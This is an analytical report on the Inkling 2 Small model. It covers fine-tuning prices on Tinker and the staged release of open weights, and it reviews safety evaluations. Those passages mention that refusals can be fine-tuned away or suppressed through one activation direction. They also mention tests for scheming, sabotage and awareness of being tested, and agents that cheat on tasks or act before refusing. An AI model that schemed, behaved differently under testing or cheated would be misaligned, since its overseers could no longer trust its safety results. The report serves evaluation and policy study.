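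SiliconANGLE (2025) is more cautious, reporting that models tuned with LoRA often produce worse output than fully tuned ones, though Thinking Machines Lab had described a version it said could match full fine-tuning. These claims can both be right, because the result depends on how much the customer wants to teach the model. An adapter should be able to hold a house style for summaries, but might not be able to hold a new field of medicine. The insurer's files come to 10 million tokens, while the two main stages of Inkling 2 Small's pre-training used 12.2 trillion, more than a million times as many, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the launch.

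LoRA also helps explain how Tinker can charge by the token. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* points out that the original parameters stay the same for everyone, so many customers' training runs can share one pool of computers.

### The price list and a worked example

TrustList gives these launch prices for Inkling 2 Small:

| Use | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Input | $0.30 |
| Cached input | $0.03 |
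| Output | $1.00 |
| Training, 64K context | $1.50 |
| Training, 256K context | $3.00 |

Input and output prices don't change with context length. The training price doubles at the longer context length, so a single very long document in a dataset can be worth shortening or leaving out.

If each of the insurer's 2,000 examples is 5,000 tokens long and the model trains on each one three times, the run uses

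2,000 × 5,000 × 3 = 30 million tokens

The fine-tuning run costs $45 at 64K context, or $90 at 256K. With batches of 40, it takes 150 steps, each costing 30 cents at 64K. Testing the model on 200 new files costs about 37 cents if each file is 4,500 tokens and each summary it writes is 500 tokens.

Fine-tuning usually takes more than one run. Trying four learning rates would bring the insurer's training bill to $180, and a mistake in the data could mean starting again. Preparing 2,000 good examples is likely to cost far more than the training.

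RL costs more because the model has to generate attempts before it can train on them. Suppose a run has 200 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. If each prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each attempt 5,000, the model generates 128 million tokens, which cost $128. Training on the prompts and attempts together takes about 179 million tokens and costs $269. Reading the prompts adds at most $15, so the total is about $400. A coding agent's attempts can be many times longer, which raises the cost.

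### The new tokenizer and the real price

The new tokenizer makes the listed prices misleading for Korean text, which takes about 31% more tokens than with Inkling-Small by Park's count.

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces. It turns a word into a single token if the vocabulary contains that word, and otherwise splits it into smaller pieces, which in Korean can be less than a syllable each. Both tokenizers have "200k" in their names, so each probably has about 200,000 entries. If so, the new vocabulary is about the same size as the old one but seems to have fewer entries for Korean.

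For the same Korean text, the increase effectively raises the training price from $1.50 to about $1.97 per million old tokens, the input price to $0.39 and the output price to $1.31. If the insurer's files were in Korean and came to 30 million tokens with the old tokenizer, the run would cost about $59 instead of $45. Park calculates that input and output through Tinker's training interface are still cheaper than with Inkling-Small after this adjustment. Training is more expensive, and so is serverless inference, a separate Tinker service for running models without training them.

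Long documents can cost much more to train on. A Korean contract that was 55,000 tokens with the old tokenizer is about 72,000 with the new one, which is too long for the 64K context. Training on it once at the 256K rate costs about 22 cents, whereas 55,000 tokens at the 64K rate would have cost about 8 cents.

The 31% is one developer's measurement for one language, and the figure could differ between a novel and a technical post full of English terms. The change for English, Japanese or program code is unknown, and it could even go the other way, since a vocabulary that gives less room to Korean has more room for other text. Customers can measure the change for their own data before spending anything by running a sample through both tokenizers and comparing the counts.

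### Evidence that customizing works

Thinking Machines Lab tested how well Inkling 2 Small responds to fine-tuning on several tasks based on customers' needs. 智东西 describes one of them, an investment analysis task built from public earnings calls. The company trained each model with RL on Tinker for 200 steps, using the same data and algorithm, and searched for the best learning rate for each. It averaged the Inkling models' results over three runs with different random seeds. Inkling 2 Small matched Inkling-Small's 200-step performance after 75 steps and finished higher.

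The comparison is well designed because it doesn't rely on one learning rate, which could have favoured one model by accident, or on a single run, which could have been lucky. But the step count doesn't show that the new model learns faster, because it may have been better at the task before training began. Nor does it show that the new model is cheaper to train. Reaching Inkling-Small's final level costs less with the new model only if each of its steps costs less than about 2.7 times as much as one of Inkling-Small's.

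In another demonstration, Inkling 2 Small did the fine-tuning itself. Its task, written by the data company Proximal, was to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, to forecast things such as the weather and the number of visits to Wikipedia pages. It had 12 hours and a Tinker budget of $500. The model wrote a test, prepared training examples and detected that eight forecasts meant to vary were all using the same random seed. It tried RL, but this made the forecasts overconfident and less accurate, so it went back to supervised training with more recent data. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. It lowered Qwen's forecasting error by about 15% on data from August and September that Qwen had not trained on.

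The most encouraging part is that the agent abandoned the failed RL attempt, since an agent that keeps going can easily spend the whole budget on a worse model. The 15% is harder to judge because an untrained small language model is a weak forecaster, and a simple statistical method might have done better than either version. The company also chose this example itself, as it did with the letter "e" demonstration in July.

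The training method can matter as much as the model. In a test reported by Thinking Machines Lab, ordinary supervised training raised the tool-use accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, from 42.9% to 63.2%. Self-distillation fine-tuning, an MIT method that uses expert examples to guide the model as it learns from its own responses, raised it to 70.6%. Tinker's example library includes a recipe for this method, so customers can try it on Inkling 2 Small.

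The best outside evidence comes from the coding company Cognition, which released SWE-2 Flash a day before Inkling 2 Small launched. SWE-2 Flash is a coding model based on the first-generation Inkling-Small. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports scores before and after Cognition's training. The last column gives Thinking Machines Lab's results for Inkling 2 Small without customization.

| Benchmark | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | Inkling 2 Small |
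|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2% | 24.0% | 25.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4% | 60.1% | 72.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 56.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% |

SWE-2 Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as Inkling 2 Small, but Cognition's training brought it close to Inkling 2 Small on FrontierCode and past it on Terminal-Bench. Cognition also made FrontierCode, so the benchmark may suit SWE-2 Flash unusually well, but the gains on the other three benchmarks are just as striking. Inkling 2 Small would probably gain less from the same training, since it has already been trained heavily on coding.

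Few Tinker customers could repeat what Cognition did. It first trained the model on a few trillion tokens of scientific articles, code and other text, then ran large-scale RL on tasks whose instructions and graders it had carefully checked. At Tinker's price for Inkling 2 Small, two trillion tokens would cost $3 million, and LoRA is a poor fit for a dataset that large. Cognition doesn't mention Tinker in its account. SWE-2 Flash is therefore evidence for the value of open weights and good training tasks, but it provides little evidence of what a $45 run can achieve.

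### Tinker or the downloaded weights

Customers who want to change every parameter have to run the training themselves. According to the University of Virginia course, full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than 60 GB of memory, compared with 16 to 20 GB for LoRA. If memory scales with parameter count, Inkling 2 Small would need more than 5,000 GB, which is about as much as eight servers with eight H100 chips each and far more than the home computers that run compressed copies of the model have.

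LoRA training could fit on a single large server. In August, the price-comparison site CloudPrice listed one with 640 GB of GPU memory at $27.45 an hour. For the $45 it would pay Tinker, the insurer could rent this server for 98 minutes. To finish in that time, the server would have to average about 5,100 training tokens per second, counting the time to load the model. If the staff needed a day to get the software working, renting the server for those 24 hours would cost $659.

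*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) similarly concludes that Tinker is cheap for occasional experiments and for large Mixture-of-Experts models, but costs roughly two to four times as much as renting GPUs for small models. Huynh writes for Beam, which sells cloud computing, so his praise of Tinker for large models is more convincing than his criticism of it for small ones. A company that trains Inkling 2 Small around the clock may still save money by using its own servers.

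Customers who only want to run the original model can also use other hosts. ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five on 13 November. Four charged the same as Tinker for input and output, and PrimeIntellect charged half as much. For agents, the price of cached input can matter more than either of those prices. A typical Intelligence Index task costs $1.18 on Tinker. If 90% of its input comes from the cache, the same task would cost about $0.83 at PrimeIntellect and $2.31 at Cloudflare, which charges $0.10 per million cached tokens instead of $0.03.

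A hospital or bank that can't send its records to another company can't fine-tune on them with Tinker, whatever the price. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own everything they put on Tinker and that it never trains on their content, and it offers encryption and private network connections. These terms are stronger than those of many online services, but the data still leaves the customer's building. Hosted training also lets the company monitor how customers use the model, which is part of its safety policy.

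Customers can also combine the two, because Thinking Machines Lab planned to make Tinker checkpoints downloadable along with the weights. The insurer could pay $45 for the training, download the result and run it on its own server, so it wouldn't be affected if Tinker raised its prices or closed. It would need Tinker again only to retrain the model, such as when the claim forms change.

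## Why hosted access came before the weights

Thinking Machines Lab offered Inkling 2 Small only on Tinker for a week, following a policy it had set out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July, a day after it published the weights of Inkling-Small.

### The argument for widening access in steps

The company's reasoning starts with the benefits of openness. Every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and someone who has the weights can examine and change them. If only a few labs had strong models, the skills needed to train and run them would stay in those labs, and everyone else would be less able to adapt or govern the technology.

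Criminals get the same freedom, and the company's main example is cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Such a model could help defenders patch their software but also help attackers break into unpatched systems. Thinking Machines Lab says it is uncertain which effect would be larger if everyone had one.

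A developer can't undo a mistaken release of model weights. The operator of an independent mirror copied the first Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab's repository and recorded the exact version. If the company deleted its own files, the mirror and every private download would still work.

The model's refusals offer little protection after release, because anyone can fine-tune them away. The company cites research showing that suppressing a single direction in a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing. Never teaching the model the dangerous material would be a more durable safeguard. In biology, much of this material consists of specific protocols and results, which a model learns from particular documents. In early experiments, researchers removed such documents from the training data, and the models did worse on harmful tasks without losing unrelated skills. The company still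 treats whether this would work as an open question, because a model that reasons well might work out the missing information.

Thinking Machines Lab considers both whether a model is safe and whether the rest of the world is ready for it. Defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but wider access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Its policy is to widen access gradually and, at each step, "choose the most open option the evidence supports".

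| Stage | What users can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted use | Send requests, if the provider admits them | Choose the users, monitor them and remove them |
| Public hosted use | Send requests | Monitor use, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model on their own data | All of the above, including for the customized versions |
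| Open weights | Copy, alter and run the model anywhere | Publish warnings or a better version |

The unusual step is hosted fine-tuning, which the company says gives customers most of the benefits of openness. It also lets them do more harm than they could with requests alone, because training can weaken the model's refusals. But the altered weights stay on the provider's computers, and the provider can stop running them. This was true of every customized version of Inkling 2 Small until the company released the weights.

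### How the Inkling releases compare

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small straight to public use and fine-tuning on the same day. The company describes the earlier Fledge-Alpha trial as a test of coding ability, not safety.

The first Inkling had no hosted-only period. When the company previewed Inkling-Small in mid-July, Willison noted that it was still being tested and that the weights would come later. About two weeks after that, the company released the weights and opened the model to fine-tuning on Tinker at the same time. The company had therefore held weights back for testing before, but in November it let customers use the model while outside testers finished their work.

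Opening hosted access first lets customers and the company learn about the model sooner, but it also lets the public use the model for a few days before its tests are complete. The company accepted that risk because it could still change the safeguards or close accounts.

Inkling 2 Mini came out on 20 November with its weights available at once. TrustList notes that Mini's model card reports internal safety tests. The July policy allows the company to skip the hosted stage for Mini, since it can choose different stages for different models. Mini is also weaker on most tasks than Inkling 2 Small, which anyone could already download.

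However, the policy also considers how easy a model is to use. Someone who could never run Inkling 2 Small privately may be able to run Mini on a laptop, so Mini's lower capability is not decisive on its own.

### What a week can reveal

A week is long enough to learn a lot about how a model performs. Vals AI published its search of the model's reasoning one day after launch, and Park had measured the new tokenizer by the next day. Thousands of users would also quickly find a crude safety failure, such as a model that stops refusing when someone repeats a request.

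The host can see much more than an outside tester. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, offers a free version of Inkling-Small. According to OpenRouter's page for that version, the company logs prompts and outputs and uses them to improve its products. Tinker's terms rule out training on customers' content, but in either case the requests pass through the host's computers, so the host can look for signs of abuse, such as one account asking for the same attack in fifty different ways.

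Rare problems are harder to find. If a company examined 100,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no serious misuse, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000, since the chance of seeing no cases at that rate is about 5%. Ten million later sessions at that rate would include about 300 cases. The calculation assumes that the company would recognize any serious misuse it saw.

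It also assumes that the people who use the model after release will behave like those who used it before, which is unlikely. A careful criminal has little reason to plan an attack using a service that keeps records, especially when the company has announced that an unmonitored copy will be available the following week. Logs that show little misuse are therefore weak evidence about the people the policy is mainly aimed at, even if they are good evidence about ordinary customers.

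Hosted access reveals little about what people will build later. Someone may find a better harness months after the release, or fine-tune the model on data that nobody used during the first week. Safety testers can anticipate some of this without public users by removing a model's refusals and measuring what it can do, as the company did with both July models.

A week also gives defenders little time. The company's example of early access is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organizations so they could prepare before the public had it. In a week, a security team could try Inkling 2 Small on its own software and perhaps fix any flaws it found, but its customers might take much longer to install the fix. The short period probably mattered less here than it would for a frontier model, because defenders already had to prepare for the stronger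 Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had come out on launch day.

### Whether the decision was still open

In July, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that its release stages don't automatically end in open weights. The company nevertheless said in the launch post, before it had all the results, that it intended to publish the weights "next week after the completion of external safety testing and red-teaming".

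This matters because most of the value of waiting comes from the chance that new evidence will change the decision. Let p be the probability that the evidence gathered during the wait stops a harmful release, H the harm avoided, and c the cost of the delay. Leaving aside any preparation by defenders, waiting is worthwhile when

p × H > c

If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as a week's delay, waiting makes sense even if the chance that it prevents the harm is only a little above 0.1%. But that chance is zero if the company would release the weights whatever the testers found.

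The announcement can reasonably be defended because the company stated only an intention, which depended on the tests. Companies often give an expected date for something that still has to pass an inspection, and customers deciding whether to build on a closed model needed to know whether it would stay closed. The company may also have had encouraging early results. The launch post still allowed for a delay if a tester had found something alarming on 9 November.

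I find this defence mostly convincing, but the wording leaves a gap.

Read literally, the condition required only that the testers finish, whatever the results. The company released the weights on schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

In July, Thinking Machines Lab judged the first generation mainly on whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Stronger models were already available to download, so Inkling 2 Small had a good chance of meeting the same standard, and the company could reasonably have expected this before the last tests were done.

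That standard depends on the existing models being an acceptable baseline, which some people dispute. In late September, Anthropic argued that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. GLM-5.3 scores close to Inkling 2 Small on the Intelligence Index, though the index doesn't measure hacking ability. If Anthropic is right, another model could add little to the risk and still be dangerous.

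Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If developers treated a 3% increase as immaterial, and twenty models in a row each raised the risk 3% above the previous level, the total increase would be about 80%. Thinking Machines Lab partly anticipates this problem when it says that finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is important but not sufficient. It doesn't say how much extra risk would be too much.

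The July post leaves open what evidence should justify the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The company promised a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions. When it launched Inkling 2 Small three months later, it cited only the July post, so it had probably not published the framework yet.

Even one published threshold would have made the November release easier to judge. For example, the company could have committed to delaying the weights if a version without refusals beat every existing open model by more than five points on a given hacking test. Readers could then have compared the test result with the threshold.

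The hosted week also gave the company a commercial advantage, because anyone who wanted the model had to use Tinker. By 13 November, other hosts were selling access to it. The company mentions only safety as a reason for the delay, and a week of exclusive sales is probably too short to have been the main one, but a longer hosted period would make it harder to tell the two motives apart.

### Critics who want faster release

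Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer, proposes a law that would abolish the hosted-only stage. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt. Gold presents this as a way to slow AI development, at a real cost to the companies.

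Under such a law, Thinking Machines Lab would have had to publish the weights on 5 November or postpone the launch. It could still have tested the model privately indefinitely, but it couldn't have watched how the public used the model while it was still able to withdraw it. That would have mattered little for Inkling 2 Small, but it could be serious for a model with new and dangerous abilities.

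In an open letter organized by Microsoft and dated 24 July, 235 companies object to the idea that hosted models are the safe choice, arguing that closed models can also be breached or misused. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open weights. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their point about breaches is sound, because if someone steals a hosted model's weights, its developer loses control of them without having chosen to.

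Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the fear of open weights after Claude Mythos Preview was exaggerated. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his argument, *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, critics forget that an attacker needs computing power and tools as well as the weights. This holds to some extent for a model as large as Inkling 2 Small, but an organized criminal group could rent a suitable server by the hour, so the cost would mainly keep out casual users.

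Ownership is another argument for releasing weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user, while acknowledging that they make it impossible to keep criminals out. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't provide this ownership, because the provider can still take the model away even after a customer has shaped it in detail.

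### Critics who want stricter release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, argues that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely. It proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. Thinking Machines Lab also says that release decisions should depend on evidence, but the two approaches could lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear. A developer that must demonstrate safety would then keep the weights closed, while one that compares its model with others already available might publish them.

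*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, suggests that more advanced models should face stricter conditions, and that in future some weights might be available only to verified users. This would add a stage between hosted fine-tuning and a public download. Thinking Machines Lab proposes similar access for vetted safety researchers, who need to study a model's internal workings.

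Such a stage would help researchers who can't do their work through a hosted service. But a single verified user could turn it into a public release by leaking the files. The more people a developer admits, the more likely a leak becomes, so this option suits a few dozen laboratories better than thousands of companies.

### The Tinker safety grants

Thinking Machines Lab is also funding research on some of the questions its policy does not answer. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on the safety of open-weight models. At $1.50 per million training tokens, $50,000 would cover about 33 billion tokens on Inkling 2 Small, or more than a thousand runs the size of the insurer's.

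Several of the suggested projects are relevant to staged release. One would measure how far a model's safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or computing power. Another would try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A third would train a model in defensive security skills and check how much this also helped attackers. Good results could be used to set the thresholds that the July post lacks, though few of these projects could have been finished in time to inform the November release.

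According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), unused credits expire after twelve months, and the grant doesn't cover university overheads. Government employees can't apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution. This appears to exclude staff of the UK AI Security Institute, even though the July post credits the institute's work on filtering training data.

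The company encourages researchers to publish under an open licence, but the terms also require its written approval first if the work uses its materials or refers to the company. A study showing that Inkling's safeguards are easy to remove would almost certainly need approval. The clause would let the company block an embarrassing paper, though the company may intend only to keep dangerous details out of print, and it may approve every paper. Researchers who download the weights and pay for their own computing don't need its permission.

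## What the safety tests examined and found

A safety test can measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, or how useful its help would be to the person asking. Usefulness matters more for a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it not to refuse.

### The tests of Inkling 2 Small

Outside testers were still testing Inkling 2 Small when Thinking Machines Lab launched it. The company said it would publish the weights once they had finished, without naming the testers or describing their tests. On launch day, the "Safety and alignment" section of the launch post and the model card published with the post couldn't have included the final results of those tests.

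The company released the weights about a week later, so it presumably considered the tests complete and the results acceptable. It is unclear who the testers were, what they measured or what they found. They may have been the four organizations that tested the first generation in July, but those tests covered much weaker models. More is known about a test published on 3 December by Arena, which ranks models by blind votes.

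### Arena's test of dangerous requests

Arena tested 15 open-weight models working as agents. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, Inkling 2 Small had the best result, helping with the dangerous request in 3.6% of its runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 8.4%, the average was about 15%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash came last with 44.2%.

Arena drew on 180,000 real conversations for 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection or real accounts, and other models graded whether it had helped. Inkling 2 Small helped in about 132 of its 3,675 runs. Its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to be due to chance. Even if each request's five runs counted as one, the margins of error would be about 1.3 points for Inkling 2 Small and 2 points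 for Kimi.

When an attacker could try each request five times, the average success rate across the models rose from about 15% to 28.8%, and the rate for MiniMax M3.1 Flash rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. The tries seem to have been separate runs, since nobody followed up within a conversation, although 凤凰网 describes them as wearing the model down. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success on each run, five tries would have worked about 95% of the time. The actual figure was lower because some requests succeed almost every time and others hardly ever do.

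The news report doesn't give the share of requests that Inkling 2 Small helped with at least once in five tries, but it must be between 3.6% and 18%. The share would be 3.6% if the model helped with the same requests on every try, and 18% if every successful run involved a different request.

Across all the models, the model helped in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call and 2.1% of those that began with a written reply. This doesn't prove that making an agent write first would make it safer, because a refusal is itself a written reply, so runs that end in refusal will often begin with one. More worryingly, in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after it had taken an action. With real accounts, that action might have sent an email or deleted a file.

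Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models in the same way, so the ranking can't show whether Inkling 2 Small refuses as reliably as Claude or GPT. The figures also cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% despite being useless.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index designed to avoid that problem. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, because anyone running a private copy can leave the filters out. The index and Arena's ranking together help distinguish a model that recognizes harmful requests from one that refuses too much.

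Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private questions to measure how often attackers get help with chemical or biological weapons in a single attempt. Against Google's closed model Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% of chemical and 6.2% of biological attempts succeeded. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gemini 4 Neon did in 8% of runs. Running the cheating test on Inkling 2 Small would be a useful check on the grader agents that Thinking Machines Lab added to the model's training partly to catch such behavior.

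### The July tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small

The July tests are a precedent for how the company examines a model before releasing its weights, but their results apply only to the first generation.

Thinking Machines Lab divided its internal tests into three parts. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including requests to agents with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

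Pairing the prompts makes it harder for a model to score well just by refusing prompts that contain alarming words. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks a model to summarize public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one. The model should answer the first request but refuse the second, because that answer could help an attacker. Testing many languages matters because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language that its safety training covered less well.

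Thinking Machines Lab said both models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models. It published no scores for these internal tests, but its model cards include scores on two public benchmarks. FORTRESS, made by Scale AI, covers risks to national security and public safety, and includes harmless requests to check for excessive refusal. StrongREJECT is another set of harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

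| Model | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

Every model in the two cards scores between 97.4% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, so the test barely separates them. DeepSeek V4 Pro is in that range but does badly on the harmful half of FORTRESS. Claude Fable 5 does best on that half but answers only 55.1% of the harmless requests. The two Inkling models balance refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones reasonably well, though Inkling-Small is weaker than Inkling on the harmful ones.

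MiniMax M2.7 has the highest score of any open model in either card on harmful FORTRESS requests, but a later MiniMax model came last in Arena's test. Because the models differ, the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that refuses well in conversation will also do so as an agent with tools.

The cards also report that both Inkling models sometimes comply with harmful requests presented indirectly or as role-play. The company advises developers to add a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. This is sensible for a public chatbot, but it won't prevent misuse by criminals who run private copies without the filter.

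Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling and each tested a different area:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

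Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Awareness of being tested matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make all its other safety results less reliable. The company concluded that Inkling and Inkling-Small were well below the leading models in the abilities an AI would need to operate outside human control.

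According to Thinking Machines Lab, the outside testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models and, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models'. The summary doesn't link either finding to particular testers. It also contains no scores, so readers have to rely on the company's account of the testers' conclusions.

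### Testing a version trained to comply

The July study most relevant to open weights applied the same tests about weapons and cyberattacks to versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small that the company had trained to comply with harmful requests.

A model that refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions might know the answers to all 98 or to none of them. A version trained to comply will attempt all 100, so testers can count how many answers would really help an attacker. If it gives ten useful answers and existing open models give twelve, the original model's refusals weren't protecting against anything new. If it gives sixty, the refusals were the main protection, and they would disappear once someone retrained a downloaded copy.

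In July the compliant versions gave attackers no new help and performed about as well as existing open models. This is stronger evidence for releasing the weights than any refusal score, but it is a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve, because a well-funded group could spend more on customizing the model or build a better harness. The company describes training its versions only to comply. A more demanding study would also try to make them better at the dangerous tasks, as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

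The same test would be the most important to repeat for Inkling 2 Small. The new model is much better at long tasks, so it may be able to do more harm without its refusals. Arena's 3.6% is encouraging for a business that plans to run the official version, but it is of almost no use for predicting what a retrained copy would do.

### The case for the added-risk standard

The standard that Thinking Machines Lab applied in July concerns only the risk that a release adds to that of existing open-weight models:

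added risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If an existing open model completes 30% of a set of attacks and a new one completes 25%, an attacker who can use either gains little from the new one. Withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model without stopping many attacks. The company also argued that defenders already faced models at least as strong as Inkling, so it wouldn't surprise them.

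This reasoning works well for attackers, who look for the best tool available, but much less well for the people Handshake AI's tests were meant to protect. A teenager with an eating disorder talks to whatever chatbot an app provides instead of seeking out the most harmful open model. If that chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fact that other models would have done the same is no defence. For such users, a developer needs an absolute standard for how the model should respond.

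The comparison with existing models also has to account for how easily people can use them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger than Inkling 2 Small but much harder to run, so Inkling 2 Small could still add risk even though Kimi K3.1 Pro already exists. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a better comparison because it is similar in size and general ability.

In July the company considered ease of use, customization, and the ability to handle images and sound. Inkling 2 Small doesn't accept audio, so the concern about sound no longer applies, but it is easier to run than the original Inkling.

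### The rising baseline

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the standard sets no upper limit on risk. In July, for example, Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling-Small and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored 40 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. In November, Inkling 2 Small was two points behind DeepSeek's newer Flash model, so Inkling's position relative to its rival had hardly changed. But Inkling 2 Small was far ahead of Inkling-Small, released just over three months earlier.

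A developer that compares its model only with its rivals' models could miss a large rise in the capabilities of all of them. The least cautious developer also has the most influence over the baseline, since one reckless release makes every later model of similar strength look acceptable.

A fixed limit would help. The company could measure how much more a model helps a person with limited expertise complete a dangerous task than ordinary reference material does, and withhold the weights if the difference exceeds a set level. It wouldn't raise that level when a competitor released a stronger model.

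One could reply that a limit observed by one company would accomplish little if attackers already had an equally capable model. I think this is right for a company whose models are well behind the strongest open ones, as Thinking Machines Lab's are in general ability. The objection has much more force against a company about to release the most capable open model in a dangerous field, because its decision would change what attackers have available. But the reply depends on how the models compare in dangerous abilities, which a general ranking doesn't show.

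### Whether the standard still fits Inkling 2 Small

Inkling 2 Small could still meet a relative standard despite its large gain over July, because other models improved too. Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes some security work, so Inkling 2 Small is unlikely to be the best open model for cyberattacks.

The model's abilities are very uneven, though. It does better on changes to existing software than its overall score suggests, and understanding a large codebase helps with finding security flaws as well as fixing them. General benchmarks are an even weaker guide to the risk from biological weapons, because a model might have modest overall ability but know a few dangerous procedures in detail. Only direct tests of a version that complies with harmful requests could show how dangerous the model is in these areas.

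The July tests for loss of control need repeating for the same reason. An agent that fails nearly every long task can't do much sabotage, even if it tries. Inkling 2 Small is a much more capable agent than Inkling-Small in Artificial Analysis's tests, so testing like Apollo Research's matters more now than it did in July.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote in July that its safety approach would have to change as its models came closer to the strongest ones. Inkling 2 Small is still far from the leading closed models, so the company can reasonably argue that it hasn't reached that point. The standard therefore probably still fits, provided that the November tests measured dangerous abilities directly, because the July results can't substitute for those measurements.

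### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing dangerous documents before training, unlike teaching a model to refuse, could still protect the model after someone retrains it to comply. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, far better than models with safeguards added after pre-training. Thinking Machines Lab also cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues as early evidence for filtering.

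O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in its context, for example in search results. An attacker who already had the right documents could therefore supply them to the model. Filtering would do more to stop someone who didn't know which documents to look for.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to a model with 86 times as many parameters. A larger model is better at working out missing facts, and it trains on so much text that small filtering errors add up. If 0.01% of Inkling 2 Small's 12.2 trillion pre-training tokens were dangerous and a filter caught 99% of them, about 12 million dangerous tokens would remain.

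Filtering works less well for hacking than for biology because dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge. A programmer who understands why a piece of code is unsafe knows much of what an attacker needs, so removing that knowledge would make a coding model worse at writing secure software. Filtering is therefore unlikely to solve the problem of cyberattacks for a model trained as heavily on programming as Inkling 2 Small.

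It is unclear whether Thinking Machines Lab filtered dangerous material out of Inkling 2 Small's data. The July model cards say only that data processing "may include" filtering to "advance safety or other objectives", which could mean removing abusive images or personal information.

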